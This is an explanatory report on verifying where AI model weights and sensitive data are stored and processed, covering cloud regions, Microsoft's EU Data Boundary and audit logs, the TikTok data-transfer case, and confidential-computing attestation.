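# Can cloud providers verify where model weights and sensitive data are?

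## What a claim about the location of data says

A cloud provider, or a company that rents from one, makes a claim about data location when it says that certain files, or the machines processing them, are in a particular place. Public bodies depend on such claims to meet data residency rules, which require an organisation to store or process data in a given territory. AI companies depend on them when an outside cloud runs their models, and governments depend on them when they restrict where advanced chips may go. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party it has to convince is the verifier. In most cases the verifier has never seen the machine and could not identify it among the thousands of others in a data centre.

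### One model, many copies

Model weights are all the numbers, or parameters, that a model learns in training. RAND, a US policy research institute, treats them as the core of a model's capabilities. A company stores them as ordinary files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication of the model among the consequences of theft.

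The size of the files follows from the number of parameters and the number of bytes each one takes. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

The weights of a large model can fit on a single off-the-shelf disk. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with 753 billion parameters. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) puts its files at 1.51 terabytes, almost exactly two bytes per parameter. Developers can make the files smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Hyperstack, a cloud company that ran it, found that it took up only 1.56 terabytes on disk, or about four and a half bits per parameter. SemiAnalysis lists versions of GLM-5.1 at two bytes per parameter and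 at one. An inspector who looked only for files of the larger size would miss the smaller version.

Two terabytes is more than any one AI chip can hold in memory, so the operator's software splits the model across several chips while it runs. *Parallelism and Scaling*, part of the manual for the open-source model-serving program vLLM, describes splitting a model within its layers, between its layers, or both, and gives an example with 16 chips in two machines. Splitting the trillion-parameter model that way would put about 125 gigabytes of weights on each chip, not counting working memory for requests in progress. The instructions for *Ling-2.6-1T*, a real open model with a trillion parameters, use eight chips, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum for that model.

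Even when a model is split across several machines' memory, each machine may store a full copy on disk. vLLM advises operators to download the model to every machine in the group or put it on storage they all share. Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3 to each machine in a small cluster, which produced four identical sets of 96 files totaling more than 6 terabytes.

Serving a model from several regions multiplies the copies again. Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines a cloud region as a physical location where it clusters data centres, in at least three physically separate groups. "In the Frankfurt region" could therefore mean any of several buildings, and those buildings may not even be in Frankfurt. AWS offers Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* shows that a request sent from Frankfurt under the European option may run there or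 in Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris. Each of those regions needs the weights within reach of its chips. Bedrock's geographic options for this model cover 18 regions in total, from Oregon to Melbourne. One copy of the example's two-terabyte model in each would come to 36 terabytes, not counting backups, the developer's master copy or duplicates on individual machines.

When a developer publishes the weights, nobody can keep count. Willison found nine providers offering GLM-5.2 a day after Z.ai's release.

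### At rest, in transit, in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, distinguishes three states of data: at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). Encryption of data at rest and in transit is now common. Protecting data in use requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software.

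A promise about data in one state, such as storage, may not cover the others, and providers sell these promises separately. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes one setting for where data is stored and another for where the model runs. The storage setting has a single option, the United States. The setting for running the model defaults to "global", meaning any available geography, and customers who restrict it to the United States pay 1.1 times the standard price on recent models. OpenAI offers storage in a chosen country and assures some of those customers that the model also runs in the region.

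Under AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, data is stored by default only in the region where the request began, but the customer's prompts and the model's outputs may travel to another region in the same geography, where AWS also stores any data it retains to detect abuse. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the global option may route a request to any commercial AWS region, including one the customer never enabled. A customer could therefore truthfully report that its database is in Frankfurt while the text it sends to the model is processed in other countries.

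### Five questions

"Where is it?" thus runs together five questions:

1. Which machine holds or processes the data?
2. What software is that machine running?
3. In what place is the machine?
4. Under whose control is it?
5. Is there a copy elsewhere?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A provider may prove that a chip is genuine without showing which country it is in. A machine in the right building may still run a program that sends the weights elsewhere. A test that finds a file in Frankfurt gives the same result whether or not there is a duplicate in Virginia, so checking one copy cannot rule out another.

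A claim that data stays within a provider's boundary may describe who controls the data rather than where it is. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5, it gave customers two routes to the same model: Bedrock, which keeps their data within AWS infrastructure, and a platform that Anthropic operates, with the charges on the same AWS bill. Even for Bedrock, AWS warned that data leaves AWS's security boundary once a customer opts into the retention that Anthropic uses to detect misuse. The data might not move far, or even leave the country, but a different company would hold it.

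Encryption complicates control further. Encrypting a file scrambles it with a key, a short secret number (32 bytes in one common standard), and the file is useless without that key. The two can be kept apart, for example with two terabytes of encrypted weights in a Frankfurt data centre and the key in a safe in California. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, organisations long kept such keys on their own premises in dedicated devices called hardware security modules. A thief cannot run the model from the encrypted file alone, but with the key can read every copy it unlocks, so for stored weights the location of the key may matter more than the location of the file.

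That holds only until somebody uses the model, because the chips need the weights in readable form and the machine has to receive the decryption key. A careful developer hands over this key only after checking an attestation report, a statement signed with a hardware key about which chip and software are running. Engineers call this step key release.

### Residency and jurisdiction

Residency concerns the territory where data is. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over data or its holder, wherever the data is. Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, says that people routinely conflate where data is, who holds the key, and whom a state can order to produce the data.

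The best-known example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It added section 2713 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which requires providers to meet their legal duties to disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. The US Department of Justice says this requirement was not new. In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, it describes a long-established international principle that a company under a country's jurisdiction can be required to produce data it controls, and adds that the act kept the legal standards for demanding data as high as before.

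The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) called members of an inquiry into public procurement to a hearing on 10 June 2025 with Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. PPC Land reports that he was asked under oath whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, and that he could not. Heise's *Not sovereign* adds that the exchange concerned data from the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. His answer did not mean that Microsoft had handed over any data, or that the data was outside the European Union. He would have had to give the same answer even if everything Microsoft had said about where it stored data was true.

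The dispute has since become diplomatic. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of cloud sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) concludes that US companies cannot satisfy these tiers while the CLOUD Act binds them. On 23 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sent a cable instructing diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026).

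Encryption limits what an order to hand over data can achieve, because a provider without the key can hand over only encrypted files. This protection, too, depends on who controls the key, regardless of where the data centre is.

Jurisdiction is probably easier to check than location. A company's seat and ownership are largely public record, and Bradshaw notes that since September 2025, EU law has required providers serving the Union to publish some information about jurisdiction for each service. There is no register where an outsider can look up a file's location.

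### Credible evidence, and who needs it

Attempts to do better often use two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so a matching hash shows that a file is exactly the right one. Every copy has the same hash, so the hash doesn't show where the file is or how many copies exist.

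A signer uses a private key to produce a digital signature on a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The US Government Publishing Office signs its electronic edition of the U.S. Code this way, so that readers can confirm that the office issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature includes the office's address in Washington, DC, but it remains valid when the file is on a laptop in Nairobi. Similarly, a signature on a statement about the location of data shows whose key signed the statement, but the statement may still be false.

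Evidence for a claim is credible if the provider could not easily produce it if the claim were false. Its strength depends on how much more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases does not help the verifier judge the claim.

Each response from Anthropic's service includes a field naming the geography where the model ran. There is no reason to think the field is wrong, and it helps customers catch mistakes in their own settings. But Anthropic's own systems fill it in, and a provider could just as easily return "us" when the model ran elsewhere, whether because of a routing error or to deceive the customer. A provider can also write a false contract clause as easily as a true one, though penalties discourage this if someone can find out. Evidence signed by hardware can be stronger because, as the Confidential Computing Consortium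 explains, a manufacturer can vouch for the hardware, which gives the verifier some assurance that malware did not generate the evidence. The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer. Every proof of location depends on at least one key or component that the verifier must assume is trustworthy, called a root of trust.

How hard forgery needs to be depends on who might cheat and what they would gain. If it requires a laboratory and physical access to the chip, that is a serious obstacle for a negligent hosting company but a modest one for an intelligence service.

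What can be verified also depends on who is checking. A customer sees only the settings, logs and responses that the provider chooses to expose. A model's developer has more leverage because it can withhold the decryption key until it is satisfied. A regulator can demand records and, where the law allows, enter the building. The public has little beyond the provider's published documentation. The same company can also be a verifier in one case and a prover in another. Anthropic is the verifier when it asks what AWS does with Claude's weights, and the prover when a customer asks where Anthropic processed a prompt. AWS is a prover to Anthropic and to its own customers, and a verifier when it needs to know who is renting its chips. A confidential report from AWS might fully satisfy Anthropic, but a customer in Frankfurt who can't see the report would have nothing to check.

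## Microsoft's EU Data Boundary and its audit logs

For most cloud customers, the evidence about location consists of a contract, some settings and a log that the provider keeps. Microsoft's version of this for Europe is the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* defines it as an area where the company has committed to store and process customers' data for its main business services: Azure (its cloud platform), Microsoft 365 (email, Teams and the Office programs), Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. It covers the 27 members of the European Union and the four members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Microsoft runs or has announced data centres in 15 of these countries. The commitment is part of the customer's contract, so Microsoft would be liable if it broke the commitment and someone discovered the breach.

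Microsoft built the boundary in stages, as Brill and Lorimer (2025) describe in *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency*. In January 2023 it covered customer data, which is anything customers put into the services. In January 2024 Microsoft added pseudonymised personal data, which is mostly log data with codes in place of people's names. It added technical support data in February 2025. Microsoft promises to store this support data in Europe but makes no general promise to process it there.

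Microsoft treats all files and software that a customer provides through the service as customer data. If an AI company uploaded its own model weights to Azure in Frankfurt, the weights would therefore seem to be covered. The weights of a model that Microsoft offers to customers would not be covered, because no customer provided them.

### Where the boundary has gaps

Microsoft publishes a long list of cases in which data leaves the boundary or people outside it access data inside. For example, engineers outside Europe can open a remote session on a European machine. The files stay on the European disk, but European privacy law treats reading them from abroad as a transfer. According to Microsoft, its staff rarely need such access to customer data, get it only for a specific task, and work from restricted computers that block removable disks.

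Microsoft makes further exceptions for support, consulting and security. It may store the title of a support case outside Europe, along with any voicemail left for the support agent and the details of cases escalated to its product engineers. It stores consulting project data in the United States. Its security teams pool pseudonymised logs from around the world, mainly in the United States, to detect, for example, one account signing in from two distant places within a short time. In rare cases, they also transfer customer data.

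The commitment does not cover previews or free trials. Network traffic may occasionally take a route outside Europe even when both ends are inside it. Microsoft's *Services excluded from the EU Data Boundary* lists Azure Front Door because it stores copies of website content around the world so that sites load faster for nearby visitors. Some optional features also send data outside the boundary. When a developer lets an AI application search Bing, for example, customer data leaves the boundary, and Microsoft specifies that its usual data protection terms do not apply to that use.

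The newest gaps in the boundary concern AI. Microsoft had announced "end-to-end AI data-processing in Europe" as part of the boundary, but in January 2026 it added an exception for Anthropic's Claude models. When a customer allowed Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to use Claude, Anthropic processed the data in the United States, while Microsoft still stored it in Europe. Microsoft later added "flex routing", which lets Copilot run its models in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand is high. It is on by default for eligible European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and Microsoft advises older customers to check their own default.

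In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) promised that Microsoft would bring Claude's processing inside the boundary by the end of 2026. At the time of that announcement, Claude was off by default for European customers. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will switch it on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled it.

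A customer who read the terms only in 2023 would have a poor idea of what they cover today. Microsoft's dated list of changes shows that, until April 2023, it handled Teams calls and messages for some EU customers in the United Kingdom. In April 2024 it removed an exception that it had listed by mistake for Forms, its survey tool. In October 2024 it described Windows 365, its remote desktop service, as fully compliant, but disclosed in the next sentence that a small number of customers' machines could not be moved into the boundary "due to unknown issues".

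These disclosures are fairly credible, since a provider gains little by inventing exceptions to its own promise. They are much weaker evidence that the list of exceptions is complete. Only Microsoft could have discovered that a few machines had stayed in the wrong place, and the same is true of any exception it has not yet noticed.

### Settings

How a customer gets its data into the boundary depends on the product. In Azure, the customer picks a region when creating a database or virtual machine. For Dynamics 365, the billing address determines the location, and for Microsoft 365, the country where the customer signed up does. Customers who buy an add-on that spreads Microsoft 365 data over several regions lose the boundary commitment, even if they are based in Europe.

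An administrator can also stop colleagues from choosing the wrong region. With Azure's built-in "Allowed locations" rule, the administrator lists the permitted regions, and Azure refuses requests to create anything elsewhere. The rule does not apply to resources whose region is "global", so it does not restrict services such as Front Door that belong to no region.

Such rules are good protection against a customer's own mistakes, which may well be the most common reason data ends up in the wrong country. They don't protect against the provider's mistakes, because the customer tells Microsoft's software where to store a file and then checks the location by reading a region name that the same software displays.

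### What a log entry records

Suppose an administrator in Lyon creates a storage account in Azure's Frankfurt region. Azure's management software checks her identity and permissions, carries out her request, and writes an entry in the activity log. The entry records the time, her user account, the network address she connected from, the operation, the full name of the new resource, whether the operation succeeded, and an identifier that links the entry to related ones. Azure keeps the entry for 90 days, during which the customer can search it or copy it elsewhere.

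Microsoft's software fills in every field of the log entry. The new storage account's region, "germanywestcentral", is a label in Microsoft's database, not a measurement taken in the building. The log is good evidence of who requested what and when, but it doesn't independently confirm where the data is, because the location is Microsoft's own claim. The log is also less complete than many customers assume, because Azure doesn't record individual reads of stored files for customers unless they turn that logging on.

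Microsoft itself logs and audits its staff's access to customer data. Customers of many services can turn on Customer Lockbox, which generally requires their explicit approval before Microsoft staff may see their data. Google's comparable feature, Access Transparency, gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content.

In June 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced Data Guardian, under which Microsoft staff living in Europe would approve and monitor all remote access by its engineers to European systems, and a "tamper-evident ledger" would record it. The product took more than a year to arrive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* that Microsoft was rolling it out with a European partner company as the overseer, and that the ledger was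 now called Production Touch Ledger. Using a partner is an improvement on using employees, because somebody outside Microsoft has at least a chance of noticing if an engineer logs in and no entry appears.

### How a log can reveal tampering

In a tamper-evident log, a reader can detect changes that somebody made after the software wrote the entries. The usual method is to chain the entries together with hashes. Call the entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and the hash function H. The software computes

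h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

and continues in the same way, so that each hash depends on its own entry and on every entry before it. If somebody edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and a reader who recomputes the chain will find the break.

But whoever edits the entry can also recompute the chain. That takes 501 new hashes, from h₅₀₀ to h₁₀₀₀, which an ordinary computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. On its own, a chain reveals an edit only if the person who made it can't change the rest of the log.

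Digital signatures make it harder to tamper with logs undetected. AWS's CloudTrail service, which records activity in customers' accounts, can issue a signed file every hour containing the hashes of the latest logs and a link to the previous signed file. An intruder who has broken into the customer's storage can delete or alter logs there, but cannot produce a matching signature without AWS's private key. The signature protects the customer against its own dishonest employees and intruders, but much less against AWS, which holds the key.

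To guard against tampering by the provider, somebody else must keep a copy of at least one hash from the log. If the customer stores the 32-byte hash h₁₀₀₀ on a machine that the provider does not control, the provider can no longer change, remove or reorder any of the first thousand entries without producing a different hash. The customer cannot use this hash to detect changes that the provider made before the copy left its systems, even ten minutes before. The value of Microsoft's new ledger therefore depends heavily on who holds the signing key, and on whether the European partner or the customer keeps its own hashes.

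### Missing entries and false ones

Chains and signatures can't protect entries that never reach the log. From 2 to 19 September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs for several cloud products, including Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to watch for intruders. Microsoft told the affected customers that a bug had stopped some of its monitoring agents, the small programs that gather log data, from uploading what they collected; no attacker was involved.

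Hash chaining would not have revealed the loss, because a chain links only the entries the log receives, and the surviving entries would have passed every check. If each machine had numbered its own events in sequence, a reader who found event 4,017 followed by event 5,230 would have known that some were missing. But numbering cannot reveal an action that never triggers logging.

Logs can also be unavailable when they are needed. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State Department and other organisations. The department noticed because it had paid for a log of individual mailbox reads, which many other customers lacked. Microsoft investigated the theft of the key but reported that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of how it happened.

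False entries are even harder to catch. For example, a configuration error could make a routing program send a prompt to Virginia while the job carries the label "EU". The logging software would copy that label into the log entry, then hash and sign the entry. Every later check would succeed, because the checks only compare the entry with what the software first wrote, not with where the prompt went. A company can be wrong about its own systems in good faith, as TikTok was when it assured regulators that it did not store European users' data in China.

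A customer can get one record that the provider does not write. According to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026), Azure customers have been able since October 2026 to keep their root encryption keys in hardware that they or a third party run. When Azure needs such a key, it has to send a request to that hardware, which can log it. Comparing this log with Microsoft's own could expose an omission in Microsoft's. The comparison would be rough, because a cloud service may reuse a working key for a while before sending another request. The hardware's log also shows that somebody used the key, but not where the data was at the time.

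### Outside audits

Auditors can see things that customers cannot. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and auditors test samples from that period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that the provider's management system meets the standard. The certificate usually lasts three years, with annual checks in between.

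This is stronger evidence than a log, because auditors can question staff, inspect configurations and visit a data centre, and deceiving them would take more than one false field. But neither scheme is about location. SOC 2 has five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), of which only security is compulsory, and a provider can earn a clean report even if no auditor has traced a customer's file to a building. To rely on a report for residency, a customer has to find a location control in it, check that the control covers the right service and region, and read how the auditors tested it. The provider also selects and pays the auditor. And since auditors work from samples of a past period, even an excellent report doesn't establish where a particular file is now.

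### The testimony in the French Senate

None of these checks addresses whether American authorities can compel Microsoft to hand over data. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France could not give the French Senate a guarantee on this point in June 2025, when he appeared with Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the public sector. ActuIA reports that the two tried to reassure the senators about data protection but conceded that Microsoft could not refuse a valid American order, with one of them saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

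Carniaux's defence was that this had never happened. The blog post *What does Microsoft's EU Data Boundary actually mean?* also reproduces Microsoft's pledge to challenge every government request for the personal data of a European public body or company where it has lawful grounds. Microsoft promises to compensate users if a disclosure breaks EU privacy law and harms the customer. The pledge has some value because weak or overbroad requests do fail when a company contests them, but it gives no protection against an order that survives the challenge.

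The EU Data Boundary is a commitment about where data is located, so it doesn't answer the senators' question about jurisdiction. Customers also can't count on the audit logs to reveal a US order for their data, because US courts can forbid a provider from telling them about it.

### Sovereign clouds in 2026

A later French Senate committee report describes reliance on large foreign providers as a risk to the sovereignty of data in the cloud, because those providers are subject to foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. The committee still narrowed the bill it was examining, partly because some local authorities would face financial and technical difficulties.

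Public buyers have begun moving to French cloud providers. According to a 2026 hearing record from the French National Assembly, the Health Data Hub, the state platform for medical research data, chose Scaleway to replace Azure after a tender. The European Commission is using the French providers Scaleway, OVH and Clever Cloud to migrate its agencies, according to the same record.

The American companies have responded by changing who runs the machines. AWS has built a separate European Sovereign Cloud, starting in the German state of Brandenburg and staffed by European residents, though Amazon still owns it. Microsoft offers "National Partner Clouds", which other companies own and operate. Microsoft's approach goes further, because an American order to Microsoft covers only data that Microsoft possesses or controls. Customers still have to trust what the partner says about where their data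 is, much as they would have had to trust Microsoft.

Azure Local, by contrast, is a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre. Stanciuc reports that its tools for running AI models can now work fully offline. A ministry that uses it this way can check in person where the machine is, but it has to buy the hardware, staff the data centre and do without the spare capacity that makes a shared cloud attractive.

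## TikTok's mistaken claim about European data in China

Microsoft can list only the gaps it knows about. TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, told a regulator for more than three years that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, and then found some there.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is TikTok's lead regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because the company's main European establishment is in Ireland. On 14 September 2021, the commission opened an inquiry into transfers to China of data about users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). TikTok said the data was stored on servers outside China, in Singapore and the United States, and that ByteDance staff in China could access it remotely.

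On 2 May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced fines of €530 million against TikTok. It disclosed in the same statement that TikTok had wrongly told it that European data was not stored on servers in China. TikTok had discovered in February that "limited" European data was stored there. It informed the Commission in April and said that it had since deleted the data.

TikTok corrected its claim when the inquiry was almost over, between one and three months after discovering the stored data. The Commission had already sent its draft decision to the other European regulators on 21 February, and none of them objected. The Commission adopted the decision on 30 April without extending it to the stored data, though it expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information. It has not publicly said how much data was stored, how long it was in China or how it got there.

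### Storage and remote access

Suppose an engineer in Beijing is trying to find out why a video won't play for a user in Madrid. She sends a request to a server in Singapore, which checks her permissions and returns the user's records. Her laptop holds the records in memory while she reads them, and may keep temporary copies. TikTok still stores the main copy in Singapore, but the data is temporarily in Beijing too.

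The law counts this as a transfer, as with Microsoft's engineers outside Europe. According to PPC Land, the Commission reasoned that staff were effectively processing the data in China. In *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, a podcast episode on TikTok's later appeal, Bateman explains that this applies even to data held only briefly in the memory of a laptop in Beijing.

TikTok had a legal reason to distinguish remote access from storage in China. According to the Data Protection Commission's (2025) summary of its decision, TikTok argued that Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone in China to hand over data stored outside the country. On that reading, Chinese law reaches less data than the US CLOUD Act, which covers data a provider controls anywhere. The Commission answered that remote access still put the data on computer systems in China. TikTok's argument also made its mistake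 about storage more serious, because it implied that Chinese authorities could lawfully demand the files the company found stored in China in February.

Checking where data is stored means finding every copy, but checking remote access means using permissions, access logs and network records to find out who can open the data and from which country. An inspector could examine every server in Singapore and find each file where it should be while engineers in China read those files every day. A similar problem arises for export rules when people abroad use advanced chips remotely.

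The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026) reports that neither side disputed that staff in China could open some of the data remotely. TikTok's mistaken claim was not about this remote access.

### What the €530 million was for

The Commission's two findings concern remote access, the only kind of transfer TikTok had told it about, so none of the fine was for the data on Chinese servers. The inquiry covered 29 July 2020 to 17 May 2023.

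The GDPR lets companies send personal data to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. China is not one of them, but a company can still send data there with other safeguards. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, a template contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Because such a contract does not bind governments, including China's, the EU's highest court ruled in *Schrems II* in 2020 that the sender must verify that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and stop sending it if it cannot guarantee this.

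TikTok's own assessment identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differ materially from EU standards. The company argued that secure, authorised remote access made up for the difference. The Commission found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" this, and fined it €485 million. TikTok had to show that the data was protected, whether or not Chinese authorities had obtained any of it.

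The other €45 million was for TikTok's privacy policy. The October 2021 version did not name China or tell users that staff there could open data held in Singapore and the United States. The December 2022 version did both, and the Commission accepted its disclosure of remote access. It listed only the United States and Singapore as places of storage. The Commission has not said when the data reached China, so this list may already have been wrong when TikTok published it.

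The Commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and stop processing any European data that was in China because of remote access, and gave it six months to do so.

In July 2025, the Data Protection Commission opened a second inquiry, this time into the stored data. According to its *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025), the inquiry will examine whether these transfers were lawful, whether TikTok gave users the required information, and whether it met its duties of accountability and cooperation with the regulator. The announcement set no date for a decision. The first inquiry took more than three and a half years, and at that pace the second would end in early 2029.

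### The appeals

TikTok appealed on 27 May 2025. Under Irish law, the appeal automatically suspended its duty to pay the fine but not the orders about transfers, so TikTok asked the High Court to pause those too. According to the judgment on that request, Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, TikTok claimed that obeying the orders would cost billions of euros, and the Commission replied that further transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk.

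The judge granted the pause. RTÉ reports that he considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to quantify. One condition, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, was that TikTok tell its users about the Commission's decision in easily understood language. The Supreme Court left the pause in place in April 2026.

On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that data is adequately protected, but the court rejected this as unworkable. A regulator may examine the company's assessment and decide "whether it in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". The regulator does not have to study Chinese law itself, because a gap in the company's assessment is enough to establish a breach.

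The court did, however, set aside the corrective orders and tell the Commission to reconsider them. It found that the Commission had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained why the company's newer safeguards did not justify a different response. At the end of June, The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported that the Commission would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions. Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026) notes that the transfers can continue in the meantime.

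Stanciuc also wrote that the court had left the fine standing. But Newman (2026) reported in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* that TikTok was still waiting in mid-July for an Irish court to decide its appeal against the fine, and that the EU's highest court was due to give guidance on the law.

### Project Clover and its outside monitor

The newer safeguards are part of Project Clover, TikTok's programme, announced in 2023, to keep European users' data in a separate "enclave", with data centres in Ireland and Norway. Employees reach restricted data through security gateways, and TikTok pseudonymises some of it. TikTok hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, to audit these controls, monitor the flow of data and report incidents.

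Most of the period that the Commission examined came before Clover. TikTok complained in court that the Commission had not properly engaged with Clover. The Commission had considered Clover when it chose its orders and decided that a suspension was still necessary, but it did not adequately explain to the court why.

How much an outside monitor can detect depends on where it is placed. At a gateway, it can detect which account requests data, which country the connection comes from, and how much data passes through. It can check this against the rules and raise an alarm while a forbidden transfer is still under way.

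But the monitor at the gateway can't see data that takes another route, or detect a copy that left before the monitoring began. Once it has let an engineer's request through, it can't tell whether her laptop in Beijing discards the records or saves them. Watching a gateway in Europe also doesn't allow anyone to search ByteDance's servers in China, where the mistaken copy was. And TikTok chooses and pays its monitor, just as cloud providers choose and pay their auditors.

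The monitoring does seem to have been useful. TikTok said in July 2025 that checks introduced under Project Clover had led it to the stored data. If so, the checks uncovered an error that the regulator's inquiry had missed for more than three years.

### Honest error

TikTok disputes the whole decision. It told The Irish Times (2025) that its approach to transfers followed EU rules and that it had always been open about its practices. On the stored data, its defence is that it found the problem itself, deleted the data and told the regulator.

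This defence deserves some weight. There is no public sign that anyone outside the company knew about the data, and TikTok's admission came just before a major decision and led to another inquiry. A company determined to deceive the Commission could have deleted the files and said nothing. But TikTok may have expected the facts to come out anyway, and it waited at least a month before admitting the mistake. In its 2025 statements, the Commission called the information inaccurate but did not accuse TikTok of lying.

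Honest mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Large companies constantly copy data for backups, analysis, testing and repairs. The lawyers who answer a regulator's questions usually rely on colleagues, who rely on diagrams and policies showing where data is supposed to be. If a program once wrote its output to a server in the wrong country, the diagrams will not show it, and the company can give the regulator a false statement that everyone involved believes.

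For a verifier, therefore, the company's honesty matters less than how hard it has looked. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a stray copy in the wrong country at 10%. An honest company that has not searched will say that there is none in either case, so its statement leaves the chance at 10%. If the company has run a search that would find 60% of such copies, and has found nothing, the chance falls to

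(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%.

If the search would find 95% of them, the chance falls to about half a percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator should ask which servers the company searched, and how, before relying on its answer. The search must also cover places where the data is not supposed to be.

Penalties help less with ignorance than with lying. The threat of a fine may persuade a company to look harder, but it can also discourage looking if the company expects to be punished for whatever it finds. The Commission opened its second inquiry because TikTok looked, found the data and reported it. If TikTok had never looked, the Commission would probably still believe that no European data had been on servers in China.

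## What hardware attestation proves about a confidential virtual machine

In hardware attestation, the processor produces a statement and signs it with a key that the cloud operator should be unable to read. TikTok's lawyers, by contrast, had to rely on colleagues and diagrams, and Azure's customers rely on log entries written by Microsoft's own software. For a machine the customer will never see, attestation is usually the best evidence available of which chip and software are running, but it does not include the machine's location.

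Suppose an AI developer in California rents a confidential virtual machine in Frankfurt. The machine has an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and an Nvidia data centre GPU, which does most of the computation when a model runs. The operator uses a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical computer into several virtual ones. On an ordinary rented machine, the hypervisor can read everything in the customer's memory. TDX encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and places a small Intel program, the TDX module, between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

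### From the chip's key to a signed report

Each TDX processor holds secret values that should never leave it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, trace how a signed report leads back to them. An Intel program, running in its own protected area of the processor, derives a signing key from the secret values. This key is specific to the machine and to the version of its security software. Intel issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Intel machine. A second Intel program then creates another key, the attestation key, and the first program vouches for it. The resulting chain is:

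Intel's root certificate → the machine's certificate → the attestation key → the signed report

The developer needs to trust only the root certificate in advance, because each link vouches for the next.

Before the processor can report on software, it has to measure it, which means computing a hash. When the virtual machine starts, the TDX module hashes its initial contents. The hashes of whatever loads afterwards, such as the operating system and the applications, go into four registers that work like the hash chain in a tamper-evident log. If a register holds the value r and the next component has the hash c, the new value is

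r′ = H(r, c)

A confidential virtual machine's software can't recompute the chain to hide a change, because the processor lets it add to a register but not set the register to a value it chooses. Changing a single byte of the operating system changes the final value, and software that loads later can't restore the expected one.

To get a report, the developer's server sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor, which produces a report containing it. According to Intel's guide to setting up TDX, the second Intel program confirms that the report came from the same physical machine and then signs it. The nonce lets the server detect an old report, from a time when the machine may have been running different software, because that report would contain the wrong nonce.

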